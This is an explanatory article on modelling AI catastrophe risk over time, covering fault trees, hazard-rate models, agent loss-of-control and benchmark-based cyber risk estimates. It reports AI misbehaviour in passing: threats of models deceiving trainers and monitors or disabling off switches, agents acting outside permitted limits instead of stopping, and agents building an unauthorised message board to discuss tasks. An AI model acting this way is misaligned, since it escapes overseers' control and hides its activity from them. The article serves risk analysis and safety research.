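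A method by Smotherman and Zemoudeh, which Xing and Amari also describe, avoids the error by putting all the phases into a single Markov model and treating a change of phase as another transition. Its rate can depend on the date and on what has failed, so an analyst could represent a developer that postpones a release after finding a broken safeguard. However, the model has as many states as all the phases put together.

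### Phases that overlap

Successive AI releases often overlap, whereas standard phased-mission methods assume that each phase ends when the next begins, as a spacecraft's ascent ends when it enters orbit. A developer may keep an old model available for customers who have built products on it, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

An analyst can treat successive releases as phases of one mission by redefining a phase as a period in which the set of available models stays the same. If releases 1 and 2 remain in use after their successors arrive, the three phases become "release 1", "releases 1 and 2" and "releases 1, 2 and 3". Each phase's fault tree has an OR gate with one branch for each available model. If all the releases share one monitoring system, its failure has to be the same basic event in every branch. Withdrawing a model also starts a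 new phase, so three releases with separate withdrawal dates can produce five phases.

If each release in the running example kept attracting its usual number of attempts, the rates for the three phases would be 0.001, 0.006 and 0.046 a year. The cumulative hazard for the year would rise from 0.0153 to 0.0177, and the probability of major harm from 1.52% to 1.75%. The increase is small because the older releases are much less dangerous than release 3.

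An open-weight model can add far more risk, even if it is less capable, because attackers can choose which model to use. In the example, an attempt with release 3 has a 0.2% chance of causing major harm, since it has to get past the filter and the monitoring first. An attempt with an unguarded open-weight model as capable as release 2 has a 5% chance. If two of the 20 yearly attempts moved from release 3 to that model, the total rate of major harm would rise from 0.04 to 0.136 a year, with no change in release 3 or the number of attackers. To include this effect, the analyst has to let the number of attempts with each model depend on which other models are available. Estimating how attackers would choose is harder than combining the trees.

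## What have models of AI catastrophe found when they included time?

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe come from static models, in which an analyst gives each cause a single probability covering several decades. A few researchers have since added dates, hazard rates or repeated attempts. Including time doesn't always raise the estimated risk, and some of the most striking results follow directly from the assumptions.

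### Static estimates

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for AI catastrophe in 2016. Its top event is a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans, and the tree covers systems that reach that level by repeatedly improving themselves. Barrett and Baum took the branches from earlier literature and offered the tree as a foundation for later calculations.

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a simpler structure, estimating the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by multiplying six probabilities. He gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems capable of strategic planning by 2070, and an 80% chance that they will have strong incentives to do so. He then gave a 40% chance that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, a 65% chance that some deployed systems will seek power in very damaging ways,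 a 40% chance that humanity will permanently lose power as a result, and a 95% chance that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith's calculation is an AND gate with six inputs. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so Carlsmith could multiply them even though the steps are linked. But the calculation includes time only as a 2070 deadline, so it can't represent a safety technique that arrives in 2050 and prevents a catastrophe that would have happened in 2055.

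### A bow-tie assessment with fixed safeguards

A June 2026 preprint makes a more detailed static estimate. It uses a bow-tie diagram, in which a fault tree on the left traces the causes of a top event and an event tree on the right traces its possible consequences. The top event is humans losing control of advanced AI by 2070. Each of the six threats has a probability and two or three safeguards, and each safeguard has a probability of failure on demand. The risk from a threat is its probability multiplied by the failure probabilities of its safeguards.

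| Threat | Probability of the threat | Failure probabilities of its safeguards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| An AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
| An AI pretends to share its developers' goals | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| Nobody can correct an AI's values any longer | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
| An AI disables its off switches | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
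| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |

The unrounded products add up to 12.4%. To allow for uncertainty, the researchers gave every input a range and drew random values from those ranges 1,000 times. The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That interval greatly understates the uncertainty about the risk. When the researchers moved only the six threat probabilities to the bottom of their ranges, the estimate fell to 8.2%, and at the top it rose to 17.9%. The gap between those estimates is three times the width of the interval. The random draws rarely produce estimates near either end because the program draws each input independently, so high values for some inputs tend to offset low values for others. But experts who have underestimated one threat may well have underestimated the others for the same reason. Moving the preventive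 safeguards to the ends of their ranges as well would give estimates from about 4% to 30%.

The researchers also assume that safeguards fail independently, but an AI that can deceive its trainers may be able to deceive its monitors too. On the path where an AI pretends to share its developers' goals, independent failures would let 13.5% of cases past all three safeguards. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, 45% would get through, and this path alone would contribute 9% instead of 2.7%.

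Nothing in the estimate changes between 2026 and 2070. The researchers note that sandboxing, which confines an AI to an isolated computer environment, becomes less effective as AI becomes more capable, but they give it a 60% probability of failure for the whole period. They based that number partly on informal experiments in which a person playing an AI tried to persuade another person to let it out. If rising capabilities raised every preventive safeguard's failure probability to the top of its range, the same formula would give about 21%.

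The estimate also can't show when the danger is greatest. A total of 12.8% could come from a constant hazard rate of about 0.3% a year for 44 years, or from almost no risk until one very dangerous decade, and a government would prepare differently for each.

On the right of the diagram, the researchers calculate an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, and conclude that mitigation would usually work after a loss of control. The number doesn't support this conclusion, because their formula multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, which accounts for most of the low score. Without that factor, the preprint's values add up to about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because several consequences can happen together.

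### When safety research can arrive first

An entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, adds dates to Carlsmith's structure. It compares Carlsmith's calculation to a hurdles race with one runner, where the only question is whether the AI reaches the finish. The entry adds other runners, and whichever finishes first decides the outcome. One added runner is alignment, a way to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, which ends the risk completely in this model. The others are catastrophes that don't involve an out-of-control AI, such as a pandemic or a totalitarian takeover.

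The inputs came from the entrant's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. On average, respondents gave a 17.8% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented, and a 9.7% chance of one caused by AI outside human control. Their median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for alignment was 2060.

The median survey answers put alignment a few years too late to prevent catastrophe, but the answers varied widely, and about 20% put alignment strictly before catastrophe. The entrant therefore simulated the race thousands of times, drawing dates at random from the answers. The chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 9.8% in the version without competitors and 6.7% in the version with them. The entrant kept the average survey probability for each step the same in both versions to show that the reduction of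 about a third came from the model's structure.

Part of that reduction comes from simulated futures in which another catastrophe happened first. The rest comes from futures in which alignment was difficult but researchers solved it in time. Inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to work on the problem.

Something similar happens in the running example. Suppose a method for removing all risk of major harm could arrive at any time, at a rate of one a year. The probability of major harm over the year would fall from 1.52% to 0.71%, a drop of more than half, even though the method would be in place for only 37% of the year on average. This is because the method is more likely to have arrived by release 3, the most dangerous release, than by the earlier ones.

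The entrant listed several weaknesses. The model treats alignment as a single event that takes the risk to zero, and assumes that alignment is limited by time, though the limit could be money or expertise. It leaves out how governments might change funding as the danger became clearer. Some survey questions were ambiguous, and the survey didn't ask specifically about catastrophe by 2070. The entrant also treated people who gave no date for alignment as believing it impossible.

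These problems make 6.7% a weak estimate, but the direction of the change is easy to explain. A static model will overestimate the risk if it leaves out a way for the danger to end, and underestimate it if it leaves out more dangerous future releases, as the snapshot of release 1 did. Adding only one of the two may make the estimate worse.

### State hazard and step hazard

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) calculates the hazard rate of an irreversible loss of human control for each month of a short, dangerous period. The period begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

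Gan, an economist, uses a distinction from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in the world, and it adds up for as long as the system exists. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. It adds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The hazard rate is

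λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period at a rate of dF/dt. The state hazard per month is h(F), and the step hazard per unit of capability is k(F). S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards, halving them each time it grows by 0.69.

Without safety knowledge, the cumulative hazard for the whole period is

H = ∫ h(F)/(dF/dt) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

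with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Halving the speed of development doubles the first term, because people spend twice as long with each system, and leaves the second term unchanged. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down evenly would therefore increase the risk.

In the running example, the rates for the three releases are state hazards. Suppose that launching release 3 also carries a one-off step hazard of 0.01. Postponing the launch by two months would reduce the year's state hazard by 0.0058, because people would use the safer release 2 for longer. It wouldn't reduce the step hazard unless the developer used the two months to make the launch safer.

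### The source of the 75%

Gan's main number, a 75% probability of catastrophe over a period that lasts 18 months at full speed, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan scales the hazard functions to reproduce the 75%, so it is the group's judgment rather than a result of the model.

Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Gan's companion paper on competing AI companies, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), treats 75% as the upper end of a range and repeats the main calculations with 25%.

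Gan bases the benefit of safety research on a second judgment from the AI Futures Project, which thinks that outside assessors and a legal cap on risk would lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan represents this policy as a 12-month pause at the start of the period. For the pause to have that effect, each month of ordinary safety research has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces later hazard.

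That assumption has a large effect on the results. In the companion paper, a shared limit on how much computing power companies may put into capability research lengthens the period from 18 to 69 months and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. This result requires safety research to remain equally effective for almost six years, by which time it has removed more than 99% of the original hazard at each level of capability.

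### Why most of the danger comes at the end

At full speed, Gan's hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month. A whole month at the final rate would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe. The last three months account for three quarters of the cumulative hazard.

This follows from two modeling choices and is not a discovery about AI. The first is that three quarters of the hazard comes from the upper half of the capability range. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) lists that share among its assumed inputs. The second is that research speeds up 28-fold as computing power grows and AI takes over more of the work, so developers cover the upper half in three months. If every unit of capability were equally dangerous, half of the hazard would still fall in those three months. If capability instead rose steadily, with three quarters of the hazard still in the upper half, that share would be spread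 over nine months.

The assumptions are plausible, since more capable systems can probably do more damage and AI is already speeding up AI research. But the model provides no evidence for them, and an analyst who doubted either one would get a different estimate of when the danger arises.

### What a pause removes

During a pause, capability stops rising, so there is no step hazard. The state hazard of the existing system continues, though it shrinks as safety knowledge grows. The developer still has to take the steps to more capable systems when the pause ends, so a pause reduces the total risk only if something improves in the meantime.

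Suppose that the developer afterwards follows the same path as before, only later. For a short pause, the cumulative hazard saved per month is then approximately

v = mA − w.

In this formula, m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the state hazard of standing still. At the start of Gan's scenario, v is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Over time, v falls, and it turns negative after 15.9 months. By then the current system is itself dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

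The effect of a 12-month pause depends heavily on what happens during it:

| 12-month pause in Gan's scenario | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| At the start, with the usual safety research and no growth in computing power | 40% |
| At the start, with capability research's computing power moved to safety | 15% |
| As above, but half of early safety knowledge becomes obsolete and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end | 30% |
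| As above, but starting after 9.2 months | 27% |
| At the start, with safety research that achieves nothing | 70% |

Gan set the value of safety research to match a judgment of 40%, so the model necessarily reproduces that figure. The other results are calculations. The 27% shows that a later pause can be better than an early one, but in this scenario only if stronger systems make safety research more productive and early knowledge also loses its value. With only one of these changes, pausing at or near the start was best or almost as good.

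The pause behind the 70% figure lowers the risk because computing power keeps growing, so when development resumes, the developer passes through the dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. This is surprising, because a pause in which nobody learns anything might be expected only to add exposure. A pause that starts later than 12.8 months into the period would raise the risk. Even for an earlier pause, the reduction assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. If step hazard rose more steeply than that, catching up after the pause could add more risk than it removed.

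An assumption about when the danger ends can change the estimated risk more than a pause does. Gan's main model counts no further hazard once AI reaches the top-expert level. One possible reason is that a system still under control could help align its successors. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two rival countries pause for 24 months while continuing safety research. The probability of catastrophe is 7% if the danger from both countries ends when the first of them reaches the top-expert level. It is 79% if each country's AI stays dangerous until that country reaches the level itself.

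### Competing hazards in an agent's attempts

Risk can also accumulate within a single task as an AI agent makes repeated attempts. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models each task as a series of attempts, any of which can end the task in one of three ways. The agent completes the task within its permitted limits, stops safely, or takes an action with an effect outside those limits, which Bouke calls a scope escape. If none of these happens, the agent tries again, until it reaches the maximum number of attempts. Most scope escapes would be far less serious than a catastrophe.

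The hazards compete because any one ending rules out the others. Let s, g and e be the chances of completion, safe stopping and escape on each attempt, and let h be their sum. If these chances stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

P(escape) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K].

If an agent has up to ten attempts, stops early only when it escapes or completes the task, and has a 1% chance of each per attempt, the probability that it escapes is about 9%. If both chances are 10% per attempt, the probability is about 45%. With unlimited attempts, it would be 50% in both cases. An escape rate reported without the number of attempts is therefore of little use for predicting how the agent would behave with more or fewer.

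Impossible tasks are the most dangerous case because s is zero. An agent that never stops will eventually escape, however small e is. An agent with a 4% chance of stopping and a 1% chance of escaping on each attempt would have at most a 20% chance of ever escaping.

Bouke also splits e into two factors: the chance that the agent tries something outside its limits and the chance that the environment lets it succeed. Halving either factor halves e. Training mostly affects the first, while network isolation and access permissions mostly affect the second.

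This model could supply a rate for the branch of the fault tree that covers harm no user asked for. Suppose agents running on release 3 face 10,000 such tasks a year and one escape in 100,000 causes major harm. The new branch then adds 0.0092 a year to the hazard rate if the escape rate is 9.2%, and 0.0446 if it is 44.6%, which is more than the 0.04 from deliberate misuse.

Bouke examined 22 incidents and 102 safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026 to see whether anyone could estimate these chances from real data. Six of the incidents involved tasks that the agent couldn't complete within its limits. In 13 incidents the agent carried on instead of stopping, and five reports didn't mention stopping. In 19 of the 22, a supposedly isolated environment was open to the internet.

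One incident shows why an agent's attempts to stop need to be recorded separately. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a configuration error. It then tried to give up seven more times. Anyone counting only completed tasks and escapes would have grouped it with agents that never try to stop.

Figures from an OpenAI test also support the concern about impossible tasks. Agents in the test built an unauthorised message board and discussed some of their tasks on it. Bouke calculated that a task no model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed on the board as a task that a model had solved. Agents probably made more attempts at the unsolved tasks, so the ratio per attempt could be smaller.

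The evaluations were less useful, and none of the 102 published everything the model needs. Effects outside the agent's limits or violations of the task's rules were recorded in 87, but only 20 of those also treated safe stopping as a separate outcome. In 79 of the 102, the published results didn't separate agents that ran out of attempts from agents that failed for other reasons.

Bouke's counts are also somewhat uncertain. A second reader who had not seen the first set of answers agreed with them on whether the task was possible in only 55% of incidents, mostly because the reports were vague. The incidents Bouke found may also not be typical. For now, the model is more useful as a list of what developers should record than as a source of probabilities.

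### Does more detail improve the estimate?

If nobody has measured the inputs to these models, a simpler model might work just as well. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, criticise static risk models but doubt that making them more complicated will help.

They criticize most current models for describing one likely attack on defenders who never change their behavior. Real attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours during an attack, and also from month to month. A model of one representative attack may therefore predict the next year poorly and the next five years even less well.

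An analyst could add dates, defenders' responses and feedback between the two sides. But each addition requires more parameters, and the number of possible correlations grows faster than the number of parameters. Going from 5 parameters to 10 raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Most models assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Modeling the correlations requires more parameters, and the uncertainty in those may outweigh the improvement. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy where data are scarce.

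The bow-tie assessment has this problem even though it is static. It calculates the 12.8% from 23 inputs, which form 253 pairs, and the researchers assumed that all the inputs were independent. Gan's model of a single frontier has 13 chosen inputs, so a model that includes time doesn't need more inputs than a detailed static one. But with fewer inputs, Gan's results depend more on the assumed shape of the curves, and changing the inputs one at a time won't show whether a shape is wrong.

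Jackson and colleagues describe one alternative, keeping the models static and updating or replacing them often. The separate trees for releases 1, 2 and 3 are a small example. This approach is less useful for decisions about future systems, such as whether to pause. Workshop participants also worried that risk modeling and AI evaluation have too few resources to keep up with new risks.

Another option is to compare several models built on different assumptions. Similar results give some reassurance, and differences show which assumptions matter most. The models may also support the same decision even when their totals differ. In the running example, release 3 is the main source of risk whether the release dates are fixed or random.

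Combining the totals into one number is harder to defend. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where researchers average several models and give more weight to those with a better record. Models of AI catastrophe have no record like the one weather models build through daily tests, so choosing their weights would require another judgment.

The published estimates also measure different things. The contest entry's 6.7% is conditional on advanced AI being invented by 2070. The bow-tie model's 12.8% has no such condition and includes deliberate misuse, while the AI Futures Project's 75% covers 18 months of development at full speed. An average of the three would have no clear meaning. Some of the models share sources, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. The contest entry uses Carlsmith's structure, the bow-tie model uses several inputs from his report, and Gan's three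 papers use the same hazard equation.

How good a model has to be depends on its use. A developer choosing between two safeguards may only need to know which reduces the risk more, and a rough model is often enough for that. A regulator deciding whether a system is too dangerous to release needs some assurance that the true risk isn't much higher than the estimate. Several workshop participants thought that current models mostly give lower bounds, because each covers only some of the ways things could go wrong.

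## How can a risk estimate be made conditional on capability thresholds?

A single figure for the risk from AI mixes two judgments: how dangerous a system of a given capability would be, and how soon somebody will build one. Two analysts may agree about the danger and disagree only about the timing, but their totals won't reveal this. A conditional estimate keeps the judgments apart. It is a risk figure for a stated capability level, scale of deployment and set of safeguards, written

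P(top event | capability, deployment, safeguards),

where the vertical bar means "given".

### A table in place of one figure

The rate of 0.001 a year for release 1 is already a conditional estimate. An analyst can use the same fault tree to calculate rates for other conditions in advance and put them in a table. The entries below are illustrative rates, in cases of major harm per year. In every column, monitoring misses 20% of the attempts that pass the filter.

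| Capability level | 5 attempts, filter misses 10% | 20 attempts, filter misses 10% | 20 attempts, filter misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 1 (1% of unblocked attempts cause major harm) | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Release 2 (5%) | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Release 3 (20%) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Release 1 is at the top left and release 3 at the bottom right. Most of the other entries describe combinations that never occurred in the running example, but they are useful for planning. For instance, if release 3's filter turned out to be no better than release 1's, the rate would be 0.08 instead of 0.04.

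To get an overall forecast, the analyst multiplies each entry by the probability of its conditions and adds the results. Suppose the analyst expects 20 attempts and the better filter next year, and gives the three capability levels probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The expected rate is 0.5 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.012 a year. A colleague who expects faster progress and assigns 20%, 30% and 50% instead gets 0.0234 a year from the same entries. If an evaluation later establishes the capability level, both can use the single entry for that level.

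The weights have to apply to combinations of conditions, because weighting each condition separately would bring back the error from averaging the inputs. Suppose next year's model is equally likely to have release 1's or release 3's capability, 5 and 20 attempts are equally likely, and the filter misses 10%. Weighting the four entries equally gives a rate of 0.026. But if the stronger model always attracts 20 attempts and the weaker one always attracts 5, only the entries 0.001 and 0.08 apply, and the rate is 0.041.

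### From a benchmark score to a probability

The arithmetic is easy once the table exists. It is much harder to find out what share of attempts would cause major harm at each capability level. The research organisation SaferAI has developed a method for estimating such inputs from benchmark scores, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide into six steps:

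1. Choose a set of scenarios. For cyberattacks, combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities, and the analysts keep a few that are plausible and representative.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these inputs for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
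4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that give indirect evidence about the inputs.
5. Ask experts how each input would change as the indicators rise.
6. Combine the answers into a probability distribution for the total harm.

For step 3, the researchers use historical data and have an expert check the results. To test this check, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test involved only one expert and one scenario.

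The indicators in step 4 come from benchmarks, which the researchers chose because they are cheap to run on each new model. The researchers rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five, from easy to hard. Indicators could also come from incident reports or from studies of how much an AI system helps people with a task.

Step 5 turns those tasks into capability levels. An expert imagines a model for which a given task is the hardest it can solve, where solving a task means succeeding more than nine times out of ten. The expert might then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to develop a particular type of malware. In the running example, experts might estimate that 1% of unblocked attempts cause major harm for an easy task, 5% for a harder one and 20% for the hardest. These estimates would fill the three rows of the table.

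For each question, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. They discuss their answers as a group and then answer again. The analysts fit a curve to each expert's final answer. For a probability they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve that cannot go below 0 or above 1. For a quantity, such as attempts per year, they use a related curve called a PERT distribution. If it runs from a to b and its most likely value is m, its mean is

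(a + 4m + b)/6.

A curve that runs from 2 to 20 attempts, with 5 the most likely, has a mean of 7. An analyst who entered only the best guess of 5 would therefore underestimate the average.

Step 6 is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values, as in the bow-tie assessment. Each run takes all its values from one expert's curves, so if an expert expects both more attempts and a higher chance of success, those two high values are used in the same run.

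Murray and colleagues point out that more people may attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, but their models don't include this link. They also assign zero probability to causes missing from the models, and they expect the method to underestimate total harm when a few extreme events account for much of it.

### The results for cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Their indicators were two benchmarks of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. For an attack in several steps, they estimated the chance of each step given that the previous one had succeeded and given the benchmark score B:

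P(attack succeeds | B) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × P(s₃ | s₂, B) × ...

Because B appears in every term, a stronger AI model can make all the steps more likely at once. This captures some of the correlation between steps that a risk model with independent steps would leave out.

One study compared attackers without AI to attackers with either of two hypothetical AI systems. The first system matched the best benchmark scores of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of Cybench and an OpenAI agent completed 12.5% of BountyBench. The second could reliably complete every task in both benchmarks. Expected yearly damage was higher with the first system than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. The estimates were higher still with the second system.

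The two decreases, for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, are probably partly an artefact of how the estimates were made. They came from five simulated experts, all versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions. Their rationale was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which by itself lowers the mean. In the earlier example, narrowing the range from 2–20 attempts to 3–7 would cut the mean from 7 to 5 without changing the best guess.

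Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium companies. Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round, because there were ten inputs and five tasks for each. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

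Nobody knows which group was more accurate. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The label "state of the art" is also out of date. OpenAI's late-2026 models, which compromised the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, are probably much closer to the stronger of the two hypothetical systems.

### Bayesian networks

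SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, in which each node is an uncertain quantity with several possible values. An arrow from one node to another means that the first node's value affects the probabilities of the second node's possible values. When new evidence fixes the value of one node, a program recalculates the probabilities for the others.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using these networks to decide whether a threshold has been reached. Their network would give the probability that the overall situation is "low", "medium", "high" or "intolerable" risk, whereas SaferAI calculates expected damage. Their sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. Their phishing example includes nodes for the number of messages and the effectiveness of countermeasures, among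 others. The same AI model could therefore be above the threshold in one year and below it in another, depending on the defenders.

They prefer this approach to fault trees, which they consider too static for adaptive AI systems. The criticism is fair for a tree with fixed inputs, but an analyst can combine the two methods. Murray and colleagues build small fault trees into their networks, and each entry in the table above comes from a fault tree. A Bayesian network doesn't automatically include time either. SaferAI's covers a single year, so a longer forecast still requires someone to predict when each capability level will arrive.

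Large networks also need a lot of information. A node with five arrows leading into it, each from a node with four possible values, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of the 1,024 combinations of those values. Jackson and colleagues note in their workshop report that the arrows can't form a loop, so a standard network can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be small and to answer narrow questions.

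### When the crossing is uncertain

Developers often don't know whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. A network with three nodes is enough for this problem, with one node for whether the model has crossed the threshold, one for the result of a test, and one for major harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate is 0.001 a year below the threshold and 0.04 above it, as with releases 1 and 3. Before any test, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has crossed. The expected rate is

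0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.0088 a year.

The developer then runs a test that detects 80% of crossings and gives a false alarm for 10% of models that haven't crossed.

| Illustrative probability | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Model has crossed | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| Model hasn't crossed | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% |
| Total | 24% | 76% |
| Chance of having crossed, given the result | 16/24 = 67% | 4/76 = 5.3% |
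| Expected hazard rate per year | 0.027 | 0.0031 |

Bayes' rule divides the chance of having crossed the threshold and getting a given result by the total chance of that result. After a positive result, the expected rate triples to 0.027. It stays below 0.04 because a third of positive results are false alarms.

After a negative result, the expected rate falls to 0.0031. This is still three times the below-threshold rate of 0.001, because there is a 5.3% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, where the rate is 40 times as high. An analyst who treated the negative result as conclusive and used the below-threshold rate would report a third of the correct figure. To bring the expected rate within 10% of 0.001, the test would have to detect about 99% of crossings.

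The same negative test result is also less reassuring when progress is fast. If the developer had started with a 50% chance of a crossing, the rate after a negative result would be 0.0081, almost as high as the 0.0088 before any test in the original case.

These numbers can help a developer decide how to use the test. Suppose an extra safeguard would stop three quarters of the harmful attempts that now get through. If the developer adds it only after a positive result, the rate expected before testing falls from 0.0088 to 0.0039. About two fifths of what remains comes from crossings that the test misses. Adding the safeguard regardless of the result would lower the rate to 0.0022. Whether that further reduction is worthwhile depends on the safeguard's drawbacks, including any legitimate requests it blocks.

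### Thresholds in company policies

Several AI developers publish policies with capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has four. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below cover only cyberattacks and come from the versions that Jackson and colleagues compared in January 2026.

| Company | Threshold | What counts as reaching it |
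|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team could use AI in place of scarce, world-leading specialists |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so raise the odds of a later catastrophe |
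| Anthropic | Automated research | AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| OpenAI | Cyber, High | AI automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | AI finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |
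| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift, level 1 | AI helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

These thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns expected harm, so it also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets defend themselves. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how much people rely on the AI, which can change without a new release. None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so an analyst couldn't use a single set of rows to compare the three companies.

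Jackson and colleagues criticise company thresholds for undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which let developers disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A few companies have used numerical thresholds. The developer Magic set one at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. An early OpenAI framework proposed a threshold at which skilled operators more than doubled their productivity on key hacking tasks, but OpenAI later dropped it.

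The baseline is often unclear too. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many developers assess marginal risk, the difference from a baseline, but choose different baselines. If the baseline is the best AI already available, it rises with every release. A rule that allowed each new model to be up to twice as dangerous as the last would allow a thousandfold increase over ten releases. A conditional table avoids this problem because its entries are absolute rates.

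Threshold definitions can also change between estimates. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026. Five of the nine have appeared since February 2026, and one of these revised the threshold for novel weapons. The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company used to promise to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, and has replaced this promise with more flexible responses. A conditional estimate should therefore record which version of a threshold it uses and describe the safeguards actually in place, instead of assuming that crossing the threshold brings new ones.

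### Anthropic's crossing in November 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell when a developer has crossed a capability threshold. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of AI progress, with automation having plausibly caused much of the increase. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, two years' progress in one is equivalent to a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, increase.

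*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts how Anthropic changed its public position on the threshold within days. On 2 November, the company wrote in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a safety document published on 9 November for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in a new filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

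The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Acting on expectations also makes sense, because by the time benchmark scores show an acceleration, the research that produced it is over. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

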